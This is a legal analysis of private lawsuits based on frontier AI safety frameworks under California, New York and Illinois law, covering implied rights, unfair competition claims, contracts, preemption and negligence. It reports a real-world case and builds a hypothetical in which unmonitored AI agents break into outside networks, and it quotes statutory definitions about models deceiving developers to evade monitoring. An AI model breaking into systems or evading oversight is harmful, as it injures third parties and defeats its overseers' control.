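# Private lawsuits based on AI developers' published safety frameworks, where only the state can enforce the frontier AI laws

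## What the three state laws require and who can enforce them

A frontier AI framework ("framework" for short) is a document in which a company that builds the most powerful AI models states how it assesses and limits the risk that those models will cause a catastrophe. A framework might set the test result at which the company starts treating a model as dangerous, describe the security around the model's files, or commit the company to having staff watch the model during experiments. The largest developers began publishing frameworks voluntarily, but California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that make publication compulsory. The laws also require a company to follow its own framework, and this requirement matters more in court.

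If a developer doesn't comply, the state attorney general can sue for a penalty. None of the three laws expressly gives a claim to a hospital that lost money because a developer broke a safety promise, a customer who believed the promise, or a shareholder who bought stock because of it. To use a framework in court, they have to rely on older law: negligence, unfair competition, false advertising, securities fraud, or suits against directors. Their chances of success depend a good deal on exactly what the new laws require.

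California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA), on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) traces the law to SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amendment that brought it close to California's text, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (AISMA). Connecticut has copied California's whistleblower protections, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

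### Whom the TFAIA covers, and what counts as a catastrophe

The TFAIA (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) covers two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about their models, report serious incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers.

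Almost everything in the California law depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from combinations of software in which the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not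 count as property damage.

### The duties

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects:

- how it builds national, international and industry standards into the framework
- the thresholds at which it judges that a model could pose a catastrophic risk
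- the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them
- its review of those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- its use of outside assessors
- when and how it updates the framework
- the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- how it spots and responds to critical safety incidents
- the internal governance that makes sure all this happens
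- catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including models that get around oversight

The law sets the topics a framework must cover and leaves most of the substance to the developer. It does not require specific safeguards such as round-the-clock monitoring, and a cautious lawyer might well advise a developer to promise little. But breaking a promise in the framework is a violation. California's law penalizes a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", even if no one is harmed.

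A developer can withdraw a promise by changing its framework, but it may not stop keeping a promise that is still published. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact the published text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

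A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, so a model still in internal testing needs no transparency report. The developer must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, which does not make them public, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

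A frontier developer must also report every "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
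2. A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and the loss of control causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Loss of control that causes bodily injury qualifies with a single victim. The 50-person and billion-dollar thresholds do not apply to it.

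Finally, no frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about their "implementation of, or compliance with," the framework. The only exception is for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances." The statement must meet both conditions, so an executive who sincerely believed a false statement may still violate the ban if a few minutes of checking would have disproved it.

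The exception covers statements only. Suppose a developer publishes an honest and reasonable promise in January and abandons it in June without changing the framework. The January statement may well be safe. The failure to comply from June onwards is a different violation, and the California Legislature attached no good-faith exception to it. (Any later assurance that the company follows its framework would be a new statement, and a hard one to defend.)

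Penalties under the TFAIA depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. The law has no rule for counting violations, so fifty unstaffed weekends could arguably be one violation or fifty. The maximum penalty would then be $1 million or $50 million, a fairly small difference for a company with revenue in the billions.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois based their laws on California's, often copying it word for word. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use substantially the same definition of catastrophic risk, ten subjects and good-faith exception. Some published summaries misstate the New York law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, gives it a threshold of 100 people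 and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, but neither figure is in the amended act.

| | TFAIA (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AISMA (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Duty to publish and follow a framework | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Transparency reports; ban on false statements | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2027 |
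| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the penalty | "only" the attorney general | The attorney general | "exclusively" the attorney general |
| Wording on private suits | None | No reading of the law may "establish, authorize or create a private right of action associated with violations" | No reading of the law may "establish a private right of action associated with violations of this Act" |

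The table's California cell is empty because, as Wilson Sonsini points out, the TFAIA reserves the civil penalty for the attorney general but lacks the express disclaimers found in the other two laws. All three laws have a clause preserving existing rights and remedies under other law, which leaves room for private suits. New York's law adds that a developer may still argue that another person or factor caused the harm.

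New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to give a state agency a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The agency can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file. In New York, the agency is an office within the Department of Financial Services, and the office can also write further rules. In Illinois, it is the state's emergency management agency. Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028.

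Under section 99, the Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework duty in section 10(a) starts a year later because it opens with the words "Beginning January 1, 2028". The subsections on transparency reports and false statements, and the section on incident reports, set no later date, so they start in 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts both the framework duty and the audit in 2028, and Wilson Sonsini agrees. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* names only the audit among the delayed obligations, which could lead readers to think that the framework duty starts in 2027.

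Because of this staging, a developer in Illinois must not mislead anyone during 2027 about its compliance with a framework that Illinois does not yet require it to have. In practice the developer will have one anyway, because California requires it. Illinois could arguably also penalize a developer for violating its framework in 2027, since the penalty clause in the Illinois General Assembly's text refers to a developer's "own frontier AI framework" and has no starting date. But the penalty probably applies only once the duty itself takes effect in 2028.

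In December 2026, only the Californian duties are in force, including all those on frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and truthful statements. The official New York code, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), still gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date of the whole article. Federal law could still displace any of these state duties, and the TFAIA expressly gives way where federal law preempts it. But in July 2026, Wilson Sonsini knew of no federal challenge to the Californian or New York law.

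### Some terms from civil litigation

A *civil suit* is a court case in which a plaintiff asks a judge to make a defendant pay money or change its conduct. The defendant does not face prison. The plaintiff usually wins by showing that its version of events is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

To bring a private lawsuit, a plaintiff needs a *cause of action*, which is a kind of wrong for which the law offers a remedy, such as negligence or fraud. Each cause of action has elements, and the plaintiff must prove all of them. For example, a plaintiff who proves that a company was careless still loses if the carelessness didn't cause the harm.

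People hurt by a breach of a statute cannot automatically sue over it. They need a *private right of action*, which lets private people sue over breaches of that particular statute. A legislature can write this right into the law or, less often, a court can find that the legislature implied it.

What a plaintiff can get depends on the claim. *Damages* are money to make up for a loss, such as repair bills, lost income, medical costs or pain, and the size of the loss sets the amount. *Restitution* is the return of money or property that the defendant got from the plaintiff. A customer who paid for a service because of a lie can ask for the price back, but a stranger who never paid the defendant usually can't get restitution, however large their loss. An *injunction* is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, for example to staff a monitoring desk at weekends. A defendant who disobeys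 one risks punishment for contempt of court. The civil penalties in the frontier AI laws differ from all of these because they punish the company without compensating anyone.

Many suits end on a *motion to dismiss*, before anyone has proved anything. In this motion, the defendant asks the judge to throw the case out because the plaintiff would have no valid claim even if every fact alleged in the complaint were true. (California's state courts call the equivalent a demurrer.) Denying the motion means only that the plaintiff may go on and try to prove the case, though news reports often read more into it.

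### The example case

A hypothetical case makes the possible claims easier to compare. A publicly traded large frontier developer in California has published a framework in which it promises round-the-clock human monitoring of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) in internal tests. But the company staffs the monitoring desk only on weekdays. One weekend, agents in a test break into a hospital's network. The attack costs the hospital $40 million, and one patient is injured because care is delayed. When the news gets out, the developer's shares fall from $100 to $88.

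The harm in this example is far below the catastrophic threshold. The hospital lost $40 million of the $1 billion required, and the shareholders' losses don't count. Only one person was hurt, and the law's threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured.

The TFAIA still applies because the developer failed to comply with its own framework, which is a violation regardless of the amount of damage. The threshold also measures risk rather than actual damage. Agents that can break into one hospital unwatched might have broken into twenty, so the promise of monitoring could still be relevant to catastrophic risk even though the loss was small. The developer probably has to file an incident report too, because it lost control of a model and a patient was hurt, although it could argue that the late treatment caused the injury, not the model. If no patient had been hurt, a $40 million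 attack might not have required a report. If the attorney general sued over the broken promise and won the maximum penalty for a single violation, it would equal one-fortieth of the hospital's loss, and the hospital would receive none of it.

In a similar case in July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over about two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, as Barmann reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of constant oversight during such tests, missed weeks of warning signs, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

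Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the TFAIA did not cover the attack. One reason may be the law's definitions, under which a hack that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion is not a critical safety incident unless the model's deception of its developer makes it one. Those definitions do not determine whether a developer has broken its own framework. The complaint's caption cites two older California laws, the public nuisance statute and the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" business practices. The remedies listed in the complaint's title do not include damages for Hugging Face.

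## What a ban on private suits blocks and what it leaves open

Lawyers often sum up the frontier AI laws in the phrase "no private right of action". IRMI, which publishes reference material on insurance and risk, even puts New York's clause preserving other legal remedies under that heading. The phrase rules out only some of the ways to use a framework in court, though a reader could easily take it to mean that private plaintiffs can do nothing when a developer breaks its framework.

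In principle, the hospital's lawyers in the example case could try four things:

1. They could sue under the statute itself, for the civil penalty that the TFAIA creates.
2. They could ask a court to imply a right to sue, on the theory that the legislature meant victims to recover damages under the TFAIA but never wrote that down.
3. They could borrow the breach, which means suing under some other law and using the violation of the TFAIA to prove an element of that claim.
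4. They could use the framework only as evidence, for example to show a jury in a negligence case that the company knew its agents needed watching at weekends.

Whether the hospital borrows the TFAIA's duty or uses the framework as evidence, it sues under older law and puts the framework before a judge. Only the borrowed claim depends on the legal duty to follow the framework, so it would fail if a court struck that duty down. The framework would still be useful as evidence, because a company that promises round-the-clock monitoring has revealed something about how it sees the risk, whether or not a statute made it publish the promise.

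Lawyers already expect plaintiffs to use the new documents this way. Lily Li, the founder of the law firm Metaverse Law, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that consumers could use developers' disclosures as evidence of unfair and deceptive practices under state or federal law. State law is the realistic basis for such a suit, because the Federal Trade Commission Act, the main federal ban on deceptive practices, does not let consumers sue under it. The law firm Cooley warns that findings from Illinois's mandatory audits may also become evidence in litigation.

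On their wording, the three laws treat the four uses like this:

| Use | TFAIA (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AISMA (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suing for the statutory penalty | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Implied right to damages | No express bar, but very unlikely | Blocked | Blocked |
| Borrowing the breach | Probably open | Disputable | Disputable |
| Framework as evidence only | Open | Open | Open |

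Under each of these laws, only the state can seek the penalty, although New York's clause, in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), doesn't use the word "only" or "exclusively".

California's new law does allow one kind of private suit. Under the bill's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation. They can ask for an injunction, and the court can award attorney's fees if they win. The hospital can't use this provision, but it is relevant to how a court would read the rest of the law.

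### Why a court is unlikely to imply a right to sue

California's courts used to be more willing to find rights to sue that a statute didn't state. In *Royal Globe* (1979), the state's Supreme Court let an accident victim sue the other side's insurer for unfair claims handling under a part of the Insurance Code that a state commissioner enforced. The court reversed itself nine years later in *Moradi-Shalal v. Fireman's Fund*, reasoning that the legislature would have created such a right in clear terms if it had wanted to.

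*Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010) applied the same approach to tips. Lu, a card dealer, had to share his tips with other casino staff, although a section of the Labor Code makes a tip the property of the employee who receives it. The Supreme Court looked for a clear sign, in the statute's words or history, that the legislature meant to let employees sue under that section. It found none, so Lu lost that claim.

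The hospital would do no better. The TFAIA gives victims no claim for damages, and its whistleblower provision weakens their case further, because it shows that the legislature could write a private right of action into the law when it wanted one. The hospital could point out that the TFAIA calls for liberal construction and compensates nobody. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Mendes* (2008), a California appeal court left open a possible exception where compelling reasons of public policy require a private claim. But the hospital can already sue for negligence, so it will struggle to show a compelling need for a second claim.

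New York and Illinois have their own tests for implied rights to sue, from *Sheehy v. Big Flats Community Day* (1989) and *Fisher v. Lexington Health Care* (1999). Under both, courts consider, among other things, whether a private suit would be consistent with what the legislature set up. The express disclaimers in the RAISE Act and AISMA settle that question against private suits.

The two California Supreme Court decisions also help the hospital, because they show that a plaintiff can lose the argument about implied rights and still have a case. In *Moradi-Shalal*, the court said that claimants could still sue insurers for fraud or infliction of emotional distress, and that the insurer's own customers could still bring contract claims. In *Lu*, it saw no apparent reason why an employee could not sue for conversion, roughly the civil counterpart of theft. The lower court had also allowed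 Lu's unfair competition claim, which was based on the same tip statute, to proceed.

### Borrowing and the missing disclaimer in California

California's default rule is much more favorable to borrowing. Its courts generally let plaintiffs in unfair competition cases rely on the breach of a statute that has no private right of action, unless the legislature has ruled this out. The TFAIA neither creates a private right of action nor forbids borrowing. A court therefore won't imply a right for the hospital to sue under the Act itself, but it will normally allow an unfair competition claim based on a breach of the Act.

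The California legislature can expressly bar plaintiffs from using one statute as the basis for a suit under another, and it has done so before. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 lets consumers sue over certain data breaches and leaves the rest to public enforcers. Under section 1798.150(c), nothing in the act may "serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law." A federal judge in California applied that sentence in *Silver v. Stripe* (2021) and dismissed an unfair competition claim to the extent that it relied on the privacy act.

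The argument that the TFAIA permits borrowing therefore runs as follows:

1. When the legislature passed the TFAIA in 2025, California courts already let plaintiffs borrow breaches of statutes that had no private right of action.
2. The legislature knew how to prevent this, because it had done so in the Consumer Privacy Act.
3. The TFAIA contains no such sentence, and restricts only who may recover the civil penalty.
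4. The TFAIA preserves duties, rights and remedies under other law.
5. So a plaintiff may borrow a breach of the TFAIA.

The comparison with the Consumer Privacy Act is useful but limited. Legislators passed that act in a hurry in June 2018 to keep a privacy initiative off the ballot, and its drafters had different worries from the people who wrote the TFAIA seven years later. A missing sentence may reflect a decision to allow borrowing, or nobody may have thought about it. Either way, the default rule favors the plaintiff. The hospital doesn't have to prove that the legislature wanted borrowing, as long as the developer can't show that the legislature ruled it out.

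A developer's best textual argument rests on the word "only". The legislature allowed only the attorney general to sue for penalties, and the developer would argue that this limit means little if customers or competitors can enforce the same duty through the UCL.

But the word "only" still has a function if borrowing is allowed. A private plaintiff under the UCL can ask for an injunction or restitution but can't collect civil penalties, so the attorney general would still be the only one who could collect the TFAIA's penalty. "Only" also excludes district attorneys and some city attorneys in California, who can sue for civil penalties under the UCL and might otherwise have claimed a role under the TFAIA too. The legislature showed the same wish to keep local government out in another clause of the act, which in AGORA's text overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier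 developers manage catastrophic risk. Because the legislature listed the laws it wanted to displace and left out negligence and the UCL, it probably didn't mean to displace them.

The clause preserving other law does not clearly settle whether borrowing is allowed. Its last part protects rights and remedies under "existing law". A developer could argue that nobody had a remedy for a broken framework before 2026, so there was nothing to preserve. The hospital would reply that the UCL already existed, and that its ban on unlawful practices has always covered violations of new statutes as legislatures pass them. The hospital is probably right, but more because of how the UCL works than because of the clause.

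The preservation clause clearly covers ordinary negligence claims. The hospital could have sued a careless AI developer in 2024, and the TFAIA does "not limit" that right. The act's findings support this reading. According to them, safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to foreseeable risks. Due care is a term from negligence law, and it would be odd for the legislature to rely on it while abolishing the usual remedy for failing to take it.

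### Was exclusive enforcement a bargain?

Developers can instead argue that the TFAIA was a compromise, because Newsom's veto of SB 1047 forced the sponsors to propose a lighter bill. Companies would have to publish their frameworks and follow them, and in return they would face modest penalties and a single public enforcer with some discretion. On this view, companies lose those protections if thousands of private plaintiffs can sue over the same breaches.

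Parts of the legislative record fit this account. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek injunctions and damages, including punitive damages, whereas the TFAIA provides only a capped penalty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, calls the bill a "light-touch approach" based on transparency.

The timing fits less well, because a penalty suit that only the attorney general could bring was already in the bill when the later negotiations took place. In April, the digest in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) described a bill about a public computing cluster and whistleblowers, with no duty to publish a framework. By the 8 July version, the bill had this penalty suit, with the amount of the penalty still blank, and a duty to publish and implement a safety protocol, the forerunner of the framework.

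In its analysis for 11 September, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the same committee listed thirteen ways in which amendments had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, none of which involved private suits. The amendments included dropping the independent audits, adding the good-faith exception and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

This is evidence that opponents didn't win protection from private suits as a specific concession. It doesn't rule out a looser bargain, because opponents wouldn't have needed to negotiate for protection they thought the bill already contained. The trade groups may have assumed that "only by the Attorney General" protected developers from private suits, but that assumption isn't written into the text.

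The July analysis describes a proposal that would have given developers a much better argument. The committee proposed sorting violations into tiers, depending on whether the company knew about them and whether they endangered anyone. For an unknowing and harmless violation, such as a late report, the company would have had 30 days after a notice from the attorney general to fix the problem before facing a penalty. A private plaintiff who based a suit on that violation would have bypassed the grace period, and a court might well have refused to allow it. The final law has no tiers or grace period, so a private suit would not disrupt any such scheme.

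The same analysis compares SB 53 with the RAISE Act, which had just passed both houses in New York. The early text of the New York bill, reproduced in *Violations* (2026) by the legal research service Counsel Stack, already disclaimed private rights of action. The committee compared the two bills' reporting deadlines, penalties and audits but didn't mention the disclaimer. Californian legislators therefore had a model two months before they finished their own bill but didn't copy it, perhaps by choice or perhaps because no one noticed it.

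This history is too weak to change the meaning of the text in either direction. A court starts with the statute's wording, and California's wording restricts penalty suits. The developer is likely to raise the bargain argument, but the hospital would probably defeat it.

### What the express disclaimers do in New York and Illinois

Borrowing is harder under the RAISE Act and AISMA because of their express disclaimers. It isn't clear how much harder.

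Both disclaimers concern how courts read the frontier laws themselves. Nothing in the RAISE Act, for example, creates a private right of action. But a negligence plaintiff doesn't need the act to create one, because the common law has long provided one. A consumer who sues over a deceptive statement in New York relies on section 349 of the General Business Law, which has its own private right of action. The Consumer Privacy Act goes further and stops plaintiffs from using it as the basis for a suit under "any other law". The New York and Illinois legislatures could have used similar words.

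The clauses preserving other remedies, such as the one in the New York State Senate's *Duties and obligations* (2026), also support the reading that the disclaimers don't bar every claim involving a developer's violation of its framework. If they did, these clauses would have much less to preserve.

Developers have a reasonable counterargument, especially in New York. The disclaimers cover private rights "associated with violations", which is a loose phrase. A plaintiff whose only allegation is that the company violated the RAISE Act arguably has a claim associated with a violation, even when suing under another statute. New York's early text in Counsel Stack also barred only readings that "establish" a private right of action, and the 2026 amendment changed this to "establish, authorize or create". A developer could argue that the legislature added the two verbs to cover indirect claims.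 But legal drafters often list synonyms, so the added verbs may not broaden the disclaimer.

New York's existing case law could matter more than the ban's wording. In *Broder v. Cablevision* (2005), a federal appeals court rejected a section 349 claim based on breaches of cable-pricing rules because the customer had not shown a deception independent of those breaches. A claim that a company violated section 349 by breaking its framework would probably fail for the same reason. But a plaintiff would have an independent deception claim if the company told the plaintiff that it monitored its agents at weekends and it didn't.

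In negligence, a similar line separates two ways of using the breach. Some states let the violation of a safety statute show, or raise a presumption of, a lack of reasonable care, and a New York or Illinois developer will argue that the disclaimer blocks this use of the frontier law. It will have much more trouble arguing that a jury can't see the framework at all. A disclaimer of private rights of action is not a rule of evidence. Neither act makes a published framework inadmissible or confidential. (Both do exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which makes some of the other documents harder to get.)

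### Contracts that include the framework

A company that buys AI services can avoid most of these questions by putting the framework in the contract. If the hospital were a customer, for example, the developer might promise it to "monitor internal agent tests at all hours, as described in our framework of 1 March". If the developer then left the desk empty at weekends, the hospital could sue for breach of contract. Its right to sue would come from the contract, and a law doesn't remove that right just by creating no private right of action.

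The one serious objection comes from *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), in which a county sued drug companies for overcharging its clinics, relying on price agreements between the companies and the federal government. Those agreements simply restated price limits in a statute that gave clinics no right to sue. The US Supreme Court threw the case out because enforcing the agreements would have amounted to enforcing the statute.

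The hospital's hypothetical contract is different because the hospital would be a party to it and would have paid for a specific promise that no statute requires. A vaguer clause, in which the developer only agrees to comply with the TFAIA, would look more like *Astra*. A careful customer would write the promises it cares about into the contract and specify which version of the framework applies, since the developer can change the published one. It would also check the liability cap, because many commercial contracts limit damages to about a year's fees, which could be far below $40 million.

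Publishing a framework on a website usually doesn't create a contract by itself. The hospital in the example never dealt with the developer, accepted no offer and paid nothing, so it has no contract claim.

### Federal preemption

Federal preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, could block any of these state-law routes. As of December 2026, Congress has not preempted the three frontier AI laws.

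President Trump's main attempt to restrain state AI laws is an executive order of 11 December 2025, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but this one directs federal agencies to go to court against state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) sets out the likely arguments and mentions that the federal government could also pressure states by withholding funding.

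One of the arguments, that state laws against biased AI force models to produce false results, has little to do with a duty to publish a safety framework. The First Amendment argument is a greater threat to the frontier laws, because they compel companies to publish information. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and deal with categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that having to explain its view of catastrophic risk is similar. The state would answer that a framework mostly describes the company's own safety procedures, which makes it closer to an ordinary product disclosure.

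The remaining argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how far states can burden interstate trade. DWT expects federal lawyers to argue that one state's standards effectively dictate how a developer manages a model everywhere. That argument has been harder to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

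The administration's position has also become harder to predict. In a second executive order, on 2 June 2026, it told several federal departments to do more to manage AI risks, though it still preferred voluntary cooperation with companies. In July, Wilson Sonsini suggested that Illinois's law might be more exposed to a federal challenge than the other two because it requires annual audits.

Congress could override state AI laws, which an executive order can't do. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. Members have also introduced separate bills, including Representative Michael Baumgartner's American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act of September 2025. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027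 will lapse.

A future federal law that displaced the TFAIA would not necessarily displace negligence or consumer law. That would depend on its wording, and small differences can decide cases. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued an engine maker after a boat propeller killed his wife. Federal law barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" on boat safety that differed from the federal one. The US Supreme Court let the suit proceed because it held that this phrase did not cover common-law claims, partly because the act separately preserved them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a catheter that had burst in his artery. The federal statute on medical devices barred states from imposing different "requirements". The Court held that this word included common-law duties, so the patient's claims failed.

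The 2025 moratorium had an exception for generally applicable laws that treat AI the same way as comparable systems. With an exception like that, the hospital could probably still sue for negligence and use the framework as evidence. It could no longer borrow a duty from the state's frontier AI law, because that duty would be unenforceable. Over time it might also lose some of the evidence, if developers stopped publishing frameworks once they no longer had to.

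Even an exception for tort claims may not protect them fully. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, although the federal safety act expressly preserved common-law liability. The claim conflicted with a federal regulation that deliberately gave manufacturers a choice of restraints. If Congress or an agency gave AI developers a similar choice about how to monitor their agents, a developer could argue that a jury cannot hold it liable for the option it picked.

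Federal standards could also affect borrowing without preempting state law. Under all three state laws, a developer can meet some duties by following a federal standard that the state has approved as equivalent. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reporting. In Illinois, it can cover the whole act if the federal standard also requires comparable independent audits. A developer that chose this option and met the federal standard would comply with AISMA to that extent, leaving plaintiffs no Illinois violation to borrow. But failing to meet the chosen federal standard also violates AISMA, so a developer that fell short could give plaintiffs a new breach to cite.

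## Negligence: the framework as evidence of reasonable care

Of all the older claims that the hospital in the example case could bring, negligence depends least on the frontier AI laws. The hospital has to prove four elements:

- **Duty:** the developer had a legal obligation to take care not to cause this kind of harm to people in the hospital's position.
- **Breach:** it fell below the standard of care, which is the conduct a court expects of a reasonable person in its position.
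- **Causation:** the breach caused the harm.
- **Compensable harm:** the hospital suffered a kind of loss that negligence law compensates.

A framework is most useful for proving breach. It is much less useful for proving that weekend monitoring would have stopped the attack, and it doesn't overcome a rule on financial losses that could prevent the hospital from recovering most of its $40 million. The patient's claim is probably worth less, but that rule doesn't block it, because negligence law has always compensated physical injury.

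### Whether a developer owes care to strangers

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code, which dates from 1872, makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), a guest had severed tendons and nerves in his hand on a cracked faucet handle that his host knew about. Older rules gave social guests little protection, but Justice Peters wrote for the court that judges should make exceptions to ordinary care only where a statute or clear public policy supports them. In deciding whether to make an exception, courts mainly consider how foreseeable and certain the harm was, how closely it was connected to the defendant's conduct, moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden on the defendant and the community, and the availability of insurance.

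The developer never dealt with the hospital or its patient, but that does not by itself rule out a duty of care, since drivers owe one to pedestrians they have never met. The developer's better argument is that its agents did the damage, and that people generally have no duty to protect strangers from harm by someone else.

In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), Justice Kruger explained how that rule works. Three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them as teenagers sued their sport's national governing body and the US Olympic Committee for failing to protect them. Under the court's two-step test, a plaintiff must first show a special relationship or some other circumstance that creates a duty to protect. The court then asks whether the policy considerations from *Rowland* weigh against that duty.

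But the hospital probably doesn't need to pass this test, because the no-duty rule protects only defendants who didn't create the danger. Kruger put the question as whether "the actor's entire conduct created a risk of harm". A developer that builds agents, starts them and gives them a route to the internet has created the risk itself. The law also doesn't treat software as a person, so the developer can't blame the agents as a third party.

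If a court did treat the agents as a third party, the hospital could rely on the developer's power over them, since one kind of special relationship depends on being able to control the person who does the harm. In the taekwondo case, the appeal court let the claim against the governing body proceed because that body registered, disciplined and banned coaches. It dismissed the claim against the Olympic Committee, which had power over the governing body but not over the coach. The Supreme Court approved the test without reviewing how the appeal court had applied it. A developer that can shut its agents down has more control over them than any sports body has over a coach.

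The policy considerations mostly favor the hospital too. A company that promises to watch its agents at all hours can hardly argue that harm from unwatched agents was unforeseeable, and two more days of staffing a week is a modest burden for a company with revenue in the billions. Insurance favors the hospital less clearly, because one attack could cause very large losses and insurers have little experience pricing them.

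The NCAA (2020), which runs college sports in the US, argued in a brief in the taekwondo case that courts should encourage organizations to issue best practices, not impose duties on them for doing so. An AI developer could adapt this argument, but it fits badly because the developer's duty comes from running the agents and would exist even if the developer had never published a framework.

New York's courts are more cautious about recognizing a duty of care. Judge Ciparick (2005), in *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera*, wrote that the factors they weigh include the reasonable expectations of society, the likely number of claims and the risk of unlimited liability. The courts recognize a duty to control others only where the defendant is in the best position to prevent the harm and liability would have some limit. A developer is in the best position to control its own agents, and the agents' direct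 attack on the hospital would probably help the hospital's case because it limits the number of possible plaintiffs.

The first rulings on negligence by AI companies concern chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbot characters. A federal judge in Florida let her negligence claims go forward, and the case later settled before trial. More suits are pending in California. Tech Justice Law announced three against OpenAI on 16 October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

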